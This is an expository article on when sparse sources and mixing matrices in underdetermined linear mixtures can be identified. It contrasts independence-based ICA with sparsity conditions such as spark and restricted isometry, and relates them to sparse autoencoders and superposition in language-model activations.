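# Identifying sparse components in underdetermined mixtures without assuming independent sources

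## What does it mean to identify a mixture?

Blind source separation is the problem of recovering hidden signals from measurements that mix them, without prior knowledge of the signals or the mixing. For example, several people at a party might talk at once while a few microphones each record a blend of their voices. The same mathematics applies to brain recordings, images and causal relations among variables. The problem is hardest when there are more speakers than microphones, which makes the mixture *underdetermined* (or *overcomplete*). Even if we knew exactly how the voices combine, we could not recover them without assuming something further about them. We could assume that they are statistically independent, as independent component analysis (ICA) does, or that only a few people speak at any one moment, as sparse component analysis (SCA) does. *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing*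 (Marvasti, Amini and colleagues, 2009) describes SCA as the case of far fewer observations than sources.

The linear model behind both approaches is

x = As.

Here x is a vector of m measurements, s is a vector of n hidden *sources*, and A is an m-by-n *mixing matrix*, also called a dictionary. Each column of A is an *atom*, the direction in which the measurements change when one source changes. The sources vary across the N samples, while A stays the same.

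Take two microphones and three speakers, so m = 2 and n = 3, and let the atoms be

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1), a₃ = (1, 1).

Suppose that at some moment s = (2, 0, 1). The microphones record x = 2a₁ + a₃ = (3, 1). Recovering s from x and A means solving two equations, s₁ + s₃ = 3 and s₂ + s₃ = 1, in three unknowns. Every vector of the form (3 − t, 1 − t, t) solves them, because a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = 0, so adding the same amount to the first two sources and subtracting it from the third doesn't change x. Any matrix with more columns than rows has combinations like this, so no matrix can undo it. Collecting more samples doesn't help on its own, since each one adds two equations and three unknowns.

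If A is also unknown, there are further ambiguities, some of them harmless. Doubling the third atom to (2, 2) and halving the third source in every sample leaves the measurements unchanged, as does swapping two atoms along with their sources. Wang and Seigal (2026), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, write that if P is a permutation matrix and D an invertible diagonal matrix, then B = APD and r = D⁻¹Pᵀs satisfy Br = As. No amount of data can remove this ambiguity. It matters little, because the numbering of the sources was arbitrary anyway, but it does mean that loudness has no absolute unit. One can compare a source with itself across samples, but not with another source. A common convention is to fix every atom at length one, which still leaves its sign undetermined.

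Other ambiguities are much worse. If s may be anything, the data provide hardly any evidence about A. Even if we replace a₃ by (1, 2), or by any other vector, the first two atoms can still produce every x by themselves, with the third source always zero. To learn anything about A, we have to narrow the *model class*, the set of matrices and sources that count as candidate explanations.

Sparsity is one way to narrow the possible solutions. The *support* of a sample is the set of sources that are nonzero in it, and a vector is *k-sparse* if it has at most k nonzero entries. Some of the older literature counts zeros instead. For example, *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform* (Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki, 2004) defines a k-sparse vector as one with at least k zeros. A matrix or a set of sources is *identifiable* if the data and the model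 class together determine it up to reordering and rescaling. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) uses "essentially unique" for the same idea.

With k = 1, the small mixture is easy to identify. Only one person speaks at a time, so every sample lies on one of three lines through the origin, along a₁, a₂ or a₃. A plot of enough samples shows the three lines, which give A. A sample such as (4, 4) then lies on the third line and can only be 4a₃. If two people may speak at once, the same sample could equally be 4a₁ + 4a₂.

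### Two questions that come apart

The k = 1 case settles two questions: whether the data determine A, and whether, given A, each sample determines its own sources. These questions are separate, even though a method that factorises data returns both a matrix and a set of sources. The answer to either can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

Start with a case where the data fix the matrix but not the sources. Keep the same three atoms, allow k = 2, and suppose there are seven samples: (2, 0), (5, 0), (0, 1), (0, 4), (1, 1), (3, 3) and (3, 1). Three directions occur twice, and they are the three atoms. A theorem by Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Sparseness Theorems and Sparse Representation of Signals*, covers this situation. If every source is active alone in at least two samples, and no sample with several active sources is a multiple of another sample, then the data fix both the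 number of sources and A. (One could also explain (3, 1) by a fourth speaker heard only once. The requirement of two solo appearances is what excludes that.) So A is settled. Yet the sample (3, 1) still has three 2-sparse explanations,

3a₁ + a₂, 2a₁ + a₃ and −2a₂ + 3a₃,

and nothing in the data favours one over the others. Knowing that sources are never negative would strike out the last and leave two.

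Wang and Seigal remark that once n exceeds m, methods that rely on independence alone can no longer recover the sources, though they may still recover the matrix. Theis and colleagues emphasize that sparsity can make it possible to recover the sources as well. Earlier overcomplete algorithms, which assumed both independence and sparsity, could use less strict sparsity conditions but could not guarantee that the sources were identifiable.

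The opposite failure needs one more dimension. Let m = 3 and n = 4, with atoms

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, 1),

and suppose that sources 1 and 2 are only ever active together, as are sources 3 and 4. Given A, the sample (5, 1, 0) has exactly one 2-sparse explanation, 5a₁ + a₂. Almost every other sample is just as unambiguous, the exceptions being those on the line where the plane of a₁ and a₂ meets the plane of a₃ and a₄. So the second question has about as good an answer as one could hope for.

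The first question has no answer, because the data show only a plane through a₁ and a₂, and any two different directions in that plane fit equally well. If we replace the pair with (1, 2, 0) and (1, −1, 0), the sample (5, 1, 0) becomes 2 times the first plus 3 times the second. Every sample remains 2-sparse, and every sample off that one line still has a single explanation under the new matrix. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two candidates, because sources 1 and 2 only appear together.

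In one experiment, Theis and colleagues also mixed four sources into three measurements, with two sources active at a time, but all six possible pairs occurred among their 1,000 samples. The data then lay in six planes instead of two, and they recovered the matrix with a small error. Their theorem on the matrix requires every combination of active sources to occur in sufficiently many samples. They state a separate theorem for the sources.

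The first question therefore depends mainly on which sources occur together, and the second depends mainly on how the atoms are arranged. The seven-sample example was difficult because three atoms had to lie in the same plane, not because the matrix was in doubt.

### What identifiability is not

A mixture is identifiable if only one answer in the model class fits the data, whether or not anyone can find that answer. For example, Georgiev and Cichocki generated a random matrix with m = 5 and n = 12 and used it to mix a source vector with only two nonzero entries, 2 and −3. For almost every matrix of that size, no other solution is as sparse, so the sample determines its sources. They then ran basis pursuit, a standard method that picks the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. It returned a vector with five nonzero entries, which missed one of the two active sources and included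 four inactive ones. Georgiev and Cichocki report that basis pursuit misses the sparsest solution in many such random draws. Their own variant, which leaves one or two sources at a time out of the sum, usually finds it.

An algorithm can also return a single answer when no unique answer exists. A program given the two-plane data above would output four atoms, and the output might not show that two of them were picked from a continuum.

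A third notion comes from work on trained networks, where "identifiable" sometimes means that separate training runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines a sparse autoencoder, a kind of network described below, as identifiable if two models trained independently on unlimited data arrive at nearly the same atoms and coefficients, up to order and sign. The paper uses this definition because nobody has access to the true sources of a real network, but anyone can train two models and compare them.

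Nelson and colleagues call such agreement a prerequisite for recovering the truth, which seems right, since two runs that disagree cannot both be correct. But agreement isn't sufficient. On the two-plane data, training with an objective that penalizes large coefficients could produce the same wrong pair of directions every time. Disagreement may mean that the data don't determine the answer, or only that the runs got stuck in different local optima.

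In this setting too, a stable matrix does not always make the coefficients stable. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, if a continuous encoder assigns k-sparse coefficients to the data, reconstructs the data to a given accuracy, and uses every atom some of the time, then there is a second encoder with the same dictionary and accuracy that chooses different supports on a non-negligible share of the inputs.

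### Why the problem arises for transformers

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. For each piece of text a transformer reads, every layer produces a vector of numbers, its *activation*. Researchers want to know what those numbers represent, but single coordinates (neurons) are often hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is some property of the text, such as "is written in French". Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, expresses this as a matrix of feature directions multiplied by a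 vector of feature values. This is again the model x = As, where m is the layer's width and n is the number of features.

Since n exceeds m, some of the directions must overlap, but sparsity is meant to keep the overlap tolerable. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with a positive value, projecting the activation onto each direction and setting negative results to zero recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

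A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sum. It is a small network trained on a large collection of activations. Its encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, which yields a long vector z of coefficients. Its decoder multiplies z by a learned dictionary D, usually with an offset, to produce a reconstruction x̂. A common form of training minimises

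‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero. The popular TopK variant drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. Either way D is a guess at A and z is a guess at s, so an SAE takes on both questions at once. It also has to find z with one quick pass through the encoder, where the classical methods solve a fresh optimisation problem for each sample.

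All of this rests on the hypothesis that activations are sums of sparse features, with more features than dimensions. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied in 2022, the experimenters chose the features and could check that the trained network stored more of them than it had dimensions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits that line of work with leading to SAEs. In a trained language model, nobody has a list of the features. Neurons that respond to several things are weak evidence for superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, rotating orthogonal feature directions away from the neuron axes also produces such neurons. Activations may also be only approximately sums of features, or the features may be less sparse than the theory needs. Even superposition would not guarantee that SAEs recover the underlying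 features, although *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) states the usual expectation that they should if networks truly employ it. If two features in superposition with the rest always occurred together, the activations would show only the plane that their directions span, not the two directions themselves.

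## What does independence provide, and where does it fail?

In ICA the sources are random variables, and independence means that the value of one carries no information about the others. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible. It contrasts ICA with principal component analysis, which only removes correlations and therefore always returns perpendicular directions.

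### The identifiability theorems

The basic theorem concerns square mixtures, where n = m and A is invertible. Comon proved that the distribution of x determines A, up to order and scale, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

Gaussian sources are a problem even when they are independent. If two such sources have equal variance, their scatter plot is a round cloud. Rotating the axes by any angle gives new coordinates that are also independent Gaussians, so the original axes can't be identified from the data.

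Mixing independent non-Gaussian sources produces dependent variables. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which underlies Comon's, shows that if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, then every variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Now suppose that a different invertible matrix and sources r also explain the data. Each entry of r is a weighted sum of the true sources. If the entries of r are independent and no true source is Gaussian, then no true source can appear in two of them. So each entry of r is a rescaled copy of one true source, and the two explanations differ only in the order and scale of the sources. Once we know A, we can invert it to recover the sources of every sample.

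*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Comon's conditions to a wider class of mixtures. As Wang and Seigal state the result for the matrix, if no source is Gaussian, then A is identifiable if and only if no two atoms are parallel. If two atoms were parallel, their sources would appear in the measurements only as a fixed combination. There is no upper limit on n, and the sources don't need to be sparse.

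A single Gaussian source is harmless in the square case but can cause trouble when n exceeds m. Wang and Seigal proved that A then remains identifiable, whatever the other sources are, if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ equals bbᵀ for some new direction b. The three atoms used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), fail this test, because b = (1, 2) satisfies

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

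So if the third source is Gaussian, there are distributions of the other two for which (1, 2) fits the data as well as (1, 1) does. The test is easier to pass in higher dimensions. A matrix with random entries passes whenever n is at most m(m − 1)/2, which allows up to 4,950 atoms in 100 dimensions.

Sparse sources avoid this problem. A Gaussian variable almost never equals exactly zero, so a source that is zero most of the time can't be Gaussian. However, the independence assumption is still doubtful for sparse data.

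Even if all the assumptions hold, knowing A is not enough to determine a sample's sources when n exceeds m, as in the party example. If we also know each source's distribution, independence lets us calculate which solutions are more probable, but a range of solutions usually remains possible.

The data may not determine how the sources are distributed, even when the sources are independent. Comon and De Lathauwer (2009), in the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*, give an example with the four atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). It starts with four independent non-Gaussian sources and two independent Gaussian noises, u and v, of equal variance. Adding 2u to the first source and 2v to the second adds (2u, 2v) to the measurements. Adding u + v to the third source and u − v to the fourth instead has the same effect. In both cases, the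 four sources remain independent and non-Gaussian. The data determine the matrix, but not which pair of sources contains the added noise.

Independence and sparsity are therefore different tools, although the literature sometimes treats them as the same. Marvasti and colleagues write that ICA can handle underdetermined mixtures if the sources are also sparse, and that it is then synonymous with sparse component analysis. But the algorithm in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) assumes only independence and non-Gaussianity to estimate the mixing matrix, though it does not recover the sources. We need sparsity when we also want the sources, or when the sources are not independent.

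### How cumulants reveal the atoms

The theorems guarantee that an answer exists without giving a way to find it. Many ICA algorithms look for it in the fourth-order *cumulant*. For a variable s with mean zero this is

κ(s) = E[s⁴] − 3E[s²]²,

where E denotes the average over samples. It is zero for a Gaussian variable and positive for one that is usually near zero but occasionally large. For several zero-mean variables, the fourth-order cumulants form an array with four indices, a *tensor*, whose entries are

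κᵢⱼₖₗ = E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ].

Two properties make this array useful. An entry vanishes whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other, so for independent sources only the diagonal entries κ(s₁), …, κ(sₙ) survive. Also, a linear map acts on each index separately. Together these give

κ(x) = κ(s₁) a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁⊗a₁ + … + κ(sₙ) aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ⊗aₙ,

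where a⊗a⊗a⊗a is the array whose (i, j, k, l) entry is the product aᵢaⱼaₖaₗ. This is a *rank-one* array, the simplest kind, and the sum contains one of them per atom. To find A, we estimate κ(x) from the data and split it into rank-one pieces.

The covariance matrix is also a sum of one rank-one piece per atom, but it's much less useful because a matrix splits into such pieces in many ways. For example, every pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane gives the identity matrix. A fourth-order array usually splits in only one way if there aren't too many pieces. Comon and De Lathauwer derive a limit on the number of pieces by counting equations and unknowns. With m = 2, the array has five distinct entries, while three atoms involve six unknowns, a direction and a weight for each. So fourth-order cumulants can't determine the three atoms of the party example, even though the full distribution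 does. A sixth-order array has seven distinct entries, which is enough by this count.

If the sources are dependent, entries off the diagonal appear. Mesters and Zwiernik (2022), in *Non-Independent Components Analysis*, recall that variables are independent if and only if their cumulant arrays of every order from the second upwards are diagonal. One of their examples of dependence is a set of sources that share a randomly varying scale, like stock returns on calm and turbulent days. The returns may be uncorrelated, but large movements come together. For two uncorrelated sources, this tendency appears in the *cross-cumulant*

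c = E[s₁²s₂²] − E[s₁²]E[s₂²],

which multiplies the arrays built from two copies of a₁ and two copies of a₂. These are not pieces that belong to a single atom, so an algorithm that expects only such pieces may go wrong. (If the sources fall into mutually independent groups, the case that Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, study, cross terms occur only within groups.)

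### Two sources that usually appear together

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Its numbers come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. There are two sources and two measurements. Each source is active with probability 0.1, and both are active with probability 0.08, so when one is active the other is active 80% of the time. An active source has a random amplitude g, uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean zero and variance one. The two amplitudes are independent of each other and of which sources are active.

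The sources are uncorrelated, because positive and negative products s₁s₂ cancel on average. A uniform amplitude of this size has E[g⁴] = 1.8, so for each source

E[s²] = 0.1, E[s⁴] = 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 and κ(s) = 0.18 − 3 × 0.1² = 0.15.

Since E[s₁²s₂²] is just the probability that both are active, the cross-cumulant is

c = 0.08 − 0.1² = 0.07.

We can take the atoms to be perpendicular and of length one. ICA usually begins by *whitening* the data, a linear transformation that makes the measurements uncorrelated with equal variances, and for uncorrelated sources this turns any invertible A into a matrix with perpendicular atoms. All that remains is to find an angle. A common way to choose it is to project the data onto a direction θ, which gives y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, and to look for the θ that maximises some measure of non-Gaussianity, known as a *contrast*. With the fourth-order cumulant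 as contrast,

K(θ) = κ(s₁) cos⁴θ + κ(s₂) sin⁴θ + 6c cos²θ sin²θ.

If the sources were independent, c would be zero and K would be largest along the two atoms. Here K is 0.15 along each atom, but at 45 degrees it is

K = 0.15 × ½ + 6 × 0.07 × ¼ = 0.18.

So ICA returns the two diagonals, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2, rather than the sources. More data would only bring its estimates closer to the diagonals. The diagonals have a cross-cumulant of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the true sources, so they are less dependent by this measure. An algorithm that searches for independent outputs is therefore working as intended when it returns them.

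### How much dependence is too much?

To find where the maximum moves, let p be the probability that each source is active and q the probability that both are. Then κ = pE[g⁴] − 3p² for each source, and c = q − p². Because cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ = 1 − 2 cos²θ sin²θ, the contrast becomes

K(θ) = κ + (6c − 2κ) cos²θ sin²θ.

The product cos²θ sin²θ is zero along the atoms and largest on the diagonals. So the diagonals win when 3c > κ, that is, when 3q − 3p² > pE[g⁴] − 3p². The terms in p² cancel, which leaves

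q/p > E[g⁴]/3.

The left side is the chance that one source is active given that the other is. The condition depends on how reliably the sources are active together and how their amplitudes vary, not on how rare the sources are. The following values keep p = 0.1 and q = 0.08 and change only the amplitude distribution, which always has mean zero and variance one.

| Amplitude when active | E[g⁴] | The diagonals win when q/p exceeds | K along the atoms | K on the diagonals |
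|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian | 3 | never | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Laplace (heavier tails) | 6 | never | 0.57 | 0.39 |

With Gaussian amplitudes the threshold is 100%, so ICA finds the right directions at any co-occurrence below that, even when its independence assumption is badly violated. At exactly 100% co-occurrence the contrast is flat because the data form a round cloud (plus many zeros), in which no method could find the atoms.

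Independence is therefore sufficient for recovery but not necessary, and we can't tell from the co-occurrence rate alone whether ICA will fail. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that a weaker condition, *pairwise mean independence*, identifies A in square mixtures for sufficiently general source distributions. Under this condition, the value of one source may change another's variance, as in the example, but not its expected value. If the condition fails in even one direction for one pair of sources, the cumulants of any single order no longer identify A in general.

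This theorem does not apply to the two sources above, even though they are mean independent, because they are not "sufficiently general" at fourth order. Uniqueness there requires every source to have a different cumulant after whitening, and both of ours have 0.15. The algorithm that Ribot and colleagues propose in effect looks for perpendicular directions at which K is level, whether or not K is at its maximum there. When the cumulants are equal, both the atoms and the diagonals are such pairs. If we change only the second source's amplitudes to ±1, its cumulant drops to 0.07 and K peaks at about 33 degrees on either side of the first atom. These two peaks are not perpendicular, and the atoms are the only perpendicular pair of level points. The algorithm, which assumes only mean independence, therefore finds the atoms, while maximising K misses them. Ribot and colleagues also found in simulations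 that enforcing full independence can make the estimates worse.

Mean independence is still a strong assumption for the features in a language model. If two features have nonnegative coefficients, as in a sparse autoencoder, and tend to occur together, seeing one raises the expected value of the other. The features are then correlated, and whitening, which treats all correlation as an effect of mixing, no longer makes the true atoms perpendicular. ICA searches only for a rotation after whitening, so it can't recover those atoms.

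### Samples with only one active source

Sparsity offers another way to find the atoms in the two-source example. Among 1,000 samples, we expect about 880 with neither source active, 80 with both, and 20 with each source alone. The 80 joint samples spread over a square, or a parallelogram before whitening. The 40 solo samples lie exactly on two lines through the origin, one along each atom. These repeated directions reveal the atoms, as in the seven-sample example.

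This argument doesn't assume independence and hardly depends on the shape of the amplitude distribution. ICA misses the lines because K is an average over all samples, and the joint samples contribute most to it. A contrast that counted exact zeros would find the correct directions, because each true source is zero in 90% of samples, while a projection onto any direction other than the two atoms is zero in only 88%. That difference comes entirely from samples where only one source is active, so it would disappear if the two sources always occurred together. Noise would also blur the lines, and with more sources there may be few or no samples with only one active.

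### Sparse sources and sparse mixing matrices

"Sparse ICA" can also refer to the assumption that the mixing matrix, rather than the sources, is sparse. At the party, each voice would reach only a few microphones, though everyone might be talking at once.

*On the Identifiability of Sparse ICA without Assuming Non-Gaussianity* (Ng, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a sparse mixing matrix A to handle Gaussian sources, which ordinary ICA can't separate. The paper considers square mixtures and uses only the covariance of the measurements, which equals AAᵀ when the sources have variance one. Many matrices produce the same covariance, so the method chooses one with the fewest nonzero entries. For instance, if the covariance is the 2×2 identity matrix, any rotation matrix fits, but only the identity, up to changes of column order and sign, has as few as two nonzero entries.

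This does not always work. The atoms (1, 1) and (0, 1) give the same covariance as (1/√2, √2) and (1/√2, 0), and each pair has three nonzero entries. Ng and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that any two sources differ in more than one of the measurements they reach, and they prove that this requirement is necessary. Their theorem also assumes that reordering the rows and columns can make A lower triangular, and that the covariance satisfies no equations by numerical accident.

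*Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) applies a related idea to nonlinear mixtures with more measurements than sources. Its condition is that for each source, some group of measurements has only that source in common.

These results are of limited help for the underdetermined problem because they cover at most as many sources as measurements, whereas superposition involves more. Whether the mixing matrix A is sparse also depends on the coordinates in which we record the data. Rotating the measurements generally makes a sparse A dense but leaves the sources exactly as sparse as before. Sparse component analysis uses the rarity of features, and a feature can be rare even if its direction involves many neurons.

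## If the mixing matrix is known, when does sparsity determine the sources?

Suppose we know the mixing matrix A and want to find the sources that produced a given sample x. If we also knew the support, we would only need to solve m equations in at most k unknowns, and the solution would be unique as long as the active atoms were linearly independent. But the support changes from sample to sample, and we have to work it out from x.

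The source vectors that are zero outside a given support form a *subspace*. The k-sparse vectors are the union of these subspaces over every choice of k sources out of n. The union isn't a subspace itself, since the sum of two k-sparse vectors can have 2k nonzero entries.

Engineers encountered unions of subspaces when they tried to sample signals with as few measurements as possible. A radar echo, for instance, may be a sum of K copies of a known pulse with unknown delays and strengths. For each fixed set of delays, the possible echoes form a subspace of dimension at most K, so the set of all possible echoes is a union of such subspaces. *Sampling Signals from a Union of Subspaces* (Lu and Do, 2008) describes a theory that covers both these echoes and sparse vectors. The proofs are in their longer paper, *A theory for sampling signals from a union of subspaces*. To apply the theory here,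 we treat the source vector s as the signal and the mixing matrix A as the measuring device.

### Why differences decide the matter

A map is *one-to-one* on a set if no two different vectors in the set give the same measurements. Lu and Do's central result is that a linear map is one-to-one on a union of subspaces exactly when it is one-to-one on the sum of every pair of them, including each subspace paired with itself. The sum V + W consists of all vectors v + w with v in V and w in W.

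Suppose that v in V and w in W give the same measurements. Since A is linear, A(v − w) = 0. Because W contains −w whenever it contains w, the differences v − w are exactly the vectors in V + W. So two different vectors in the union give the same measurements exactly when A maps a nonzero vector in some V + W to zero. A linear map is one-to-one on a subspace exactly when it maps only zero to zero.

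Each V + W is a subspace, even though the union generally is not, so we can check each pair by computing a rank. A linear map that is one-to-one on a d-dimensional subspace needs at least d output dimensions, so the number of measurements m must be at least the largest dimension of any pairwise sum. Anastasio and Cabrelli (2009) prove this bound in *Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces*, where they extend the theory to more general infinite-dimensional signals.

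The minimum number of measurements can be larger than the number of parameters that describe a signal. Lu and Do illustrate this with signals made of several polynomial pieces. A signal with three straight pieces has eight free parameters, two for each piece and one for each of the two breaks. Determining it takes ten measurements, because the difference of two such signals can have five pieces, and signals with five straight pieces and fixed breaks form a ten-dimensional subspace.

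### The spark condition

If V contains the k-sparse vectors supported on one set of k sources and W those supported on another, the pairwise sum V + W contains every vector supported on the union of the two sets. This union has at most 2k sources, and if n is at least 2k, every set of 2k sources is such a union. A is therefore one-to-one on the k-sparse vectors exactly when no nonzero vector with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies As = 0, which means that every set of 2k atoms must be linearly independent.

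The usual way to express this is through the *spark* of A, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. The condition becomes

spark(A) > 2k.

*Can We Allow Linear Dependencies in the Dictionary in the Sparse Synthesis Framework?* (Giryes and Elad, 2013) states this condition in an equivalent form, that a solution with fewer than spark/2 nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one. The three atoms in the party example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), have spark 3 because no two are parallel but all three lie in a plane. So one active speaker is always identifiable and two are not. No matrix can have a spark above m + 1, since any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are dependent, which again shows that m must be at least 2k.

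If two different source vectors s and r both explain a sample, then A(s − r) = 0, so s − r has at least spark(A) nonzero entries. If s has k nonzero entries, r must have at least spark(A) − k. When the spark is large and s is very sparse, any other explanation of the sample is therefore far less sparse.

The spark condition concerns recovery of the sources, and a method can reconstruct x well while getting the sources wrong. Giryes and Elad built a dictionary of 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions, in which each of the last 1,000 atoms was a random combination of three of the first 1,000. They generated sparse combinations of these atoms, took random linear measurements of them, and used basis pursuit to try to recover both the combined signal and its coefficients. The spark was 4, so the condition covered only signals with one active atom. The method almost never found the right coefficients,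 but in most cases it recovered the signal. Even with as many measurements as dimensions, the coefficients were usually wrong. A low reconstruction error is thus weak evidence that a decoder has found the true sources.

### Every sample, or almost every sample

The spark condition protects against the worst possible sample. We can get by with less if we are willing to ignore rare coincidences. Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out how much less. They assume a finite number of subspaces, each of dimension at most k, and write k_max for the largest dimension of the sum of two different subspaces. Then:

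- If m is at least k_max, almost every m-by-n matrix is one-to-one on the whole union. If m is smaller than k_max, no matrix is.
- If m is greater than k but smaller than k_max, almost every matrix is one-to-one on almost all of the union.

"Almost every matrix" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of all matrices, so a matrix drawn at random from a continuous distribution works with probability one. For a more general kind of union, Lu and Do had shown that suitable matrices lie arbitrarily close to any given matrix. This is a weaker result, since the rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number but have zero total length. "Almost all of the union" has a similar meaning within each subspace. Given which sources are active, their values must come from a distribution that gives zero probability to any lower-dimensional set. For k-sparse vectors, k_max is 2k, so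 2k measurements are enough for every sample and k + 1 for almost every one.

The smallest interesting case is m = 3 and k = 2, where three measurements fall short of 2k = 4 but reach k + 1. Take the four atoms from the first section,

a₁ = (1, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1), a₄ = (1, 1, 1),

and now let any two sources be active together. The samples fill six planes through the origin, one for each pair. Any two planes in three dimensions meet in a line, so there is no way to avoid overlaps altogether. Two planes that share an atom, such as those of a₁, a₂ and a₁, a₃, meet along that atom. This causes no trouble because a sample on that line has only one active source. The trouble comes from pairs with no atom in common. There are three ways to divide four atoms into two pairs, and each gives one ambiguous line:

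a₁ + a₂ = a₄ − a₃ = (1, 1, 0),
a₁ + a₃ = a₄ − a₂ = (1, 0, 1),
a₂ + a₃ = a₄ − a₁ = (0, 1, 1).

Every other 2-sparse sample has only one 2-sparse explanation. Sources 1 and 2 produce an ambiguous sample only when their values are exactly equal, which has probability zero if the two values have a joint density. With this dictionary, requiring the sources to be nonnegative would also remove the ambiguity, since every right-hand side above contains a minus sign. But if we replace a₄ by (1, 1, −1), then a₁ + a₂ = a₃ + a₄, and nonnegativity no longer removes the ambiguity.

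The general reason is a short argument about ranks, which Tropp (2010), in *The Sparsity Gap*, sets out. Let S be the true support, with linearly independent atoms, and let T be another set of atoms. The samples from S that T can also explain lie where the two spans intersect. If that intersection is smaller than the whole span of S, it has zero volume there, and values from a continuous distribution almost never land in it. So T is a serious rival only if every atom in S lies in the span of T. When every set of k + 1 atoms is independent, this cannot happen for a T of at most k atoms unless T already contains S. The condition for almost every sample is therefore

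spark(A) > k + 1,

compared with spark(A) > 2k for every sample.

This also explains the theorem about sources by Theis and colleagues. They assume that every m-by-m submatrix of A is invertible, which is equivalent to A having a spark of m + 1. They conclude that, outside a set of measure zero, each sample has only one explanation with at most m − 1 active sources. The second result of Blumensath and Davies allows the same number of active sources, but it covers all matrices except an unspecified set of measure zero, whereas we could in principle check the condition of Theis and colleagues for a given matrix.

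Theis and colleagues tested a case where only the "almost every" result applies, with four sources, three measurements and two active sources. They recovered the sources with signal-to-noise ratios of 36 to 38 decibels, which means the error had at most about 1/4,000 of the signal's power. When they added 1% noise to the measurements, the average ratio fell to 20 decibels, or an error with 1/100 of the signal's power. Part of the loss came from a less accurate estimate of the matrix, so the experiment does not separate the effect of noise on estimating the matrix from its effect on recovering the sources.

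None of these results assumes independent sources, and the spark condition for every sample makes no assumption about the sources' distribution. The "almost every" version allows correlated values that have some free variation, but an exact relation between them can put all of the data inside the set that the theorem leaves out. For instance, if sources 1 and 2 in the four-atom example always had the same value when active together, every sample they jointly produced would lie on the ambiguous line through (1, 1, 0).

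### Noise

Samples with more than one 2-sparse explanation have probability zero, but samples close to them have positive probability, and measurement errors can make the two hard to tell apart. The sample 2a₁ + 2.04a₂ = (2, 2.04, 0) has one 2-sparse explanation, but it is only 0.04 away from 2a₄ − 2a₃ = (2, 2, 0), which uses sources 3 and 4 instead. An error of that size could lead us to the wrong support. If the active values are independent and Gaussian with variance one, sources 1 and 2 differ by less than 0.1 in about 6% of the samples in which both are active.

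Even a matrix that satisfies the spark condition can have this problem. Let two atoms of length one point in directions one degree apart, with k = 1 and m = 2. The spark is 3, so every sample determines its source. Yet the two atoms are only 0.017 apart, while the source vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart. Decoding can therefore turn a small measurement error into a source error about 80 times as large.

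Lu and Do therefore define a stricter property. A is *stable* on a union of subspaces if there are constants α > 0 and β such that, for any two vectors s and r in the union,

α‖s − r‖² ≤ ‖As − Ar‖² ≤ β‖s − r‖².

The earlier argument about differences also shows that this holds exactly when α‖y‖² ≤ ‖Ay‖² ≤ β‖y‖² for every y in every pairwise sum, with the same α and β throughout. The ratio β/α measures how unevenly A scales vectors in different directions.

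For k-sparse vectors this is the *restricted isometry property* (RIP). Its constant δₖ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₖ)‖s‖² ≤ ‖As‖² ≤ (1 + δₖ)‖s‖²

holds for every k-sparse s. A value near zero means that A almost preserves the length of every sparse vector. To compare two k-sparse vectors we need δ₂ₖ, since their difference can have 2k nonzero entries. If δ₂ₖ is less than one, A cannot map a nonzero 2k-sparse vector to zero, so the spark exceeds 2k.

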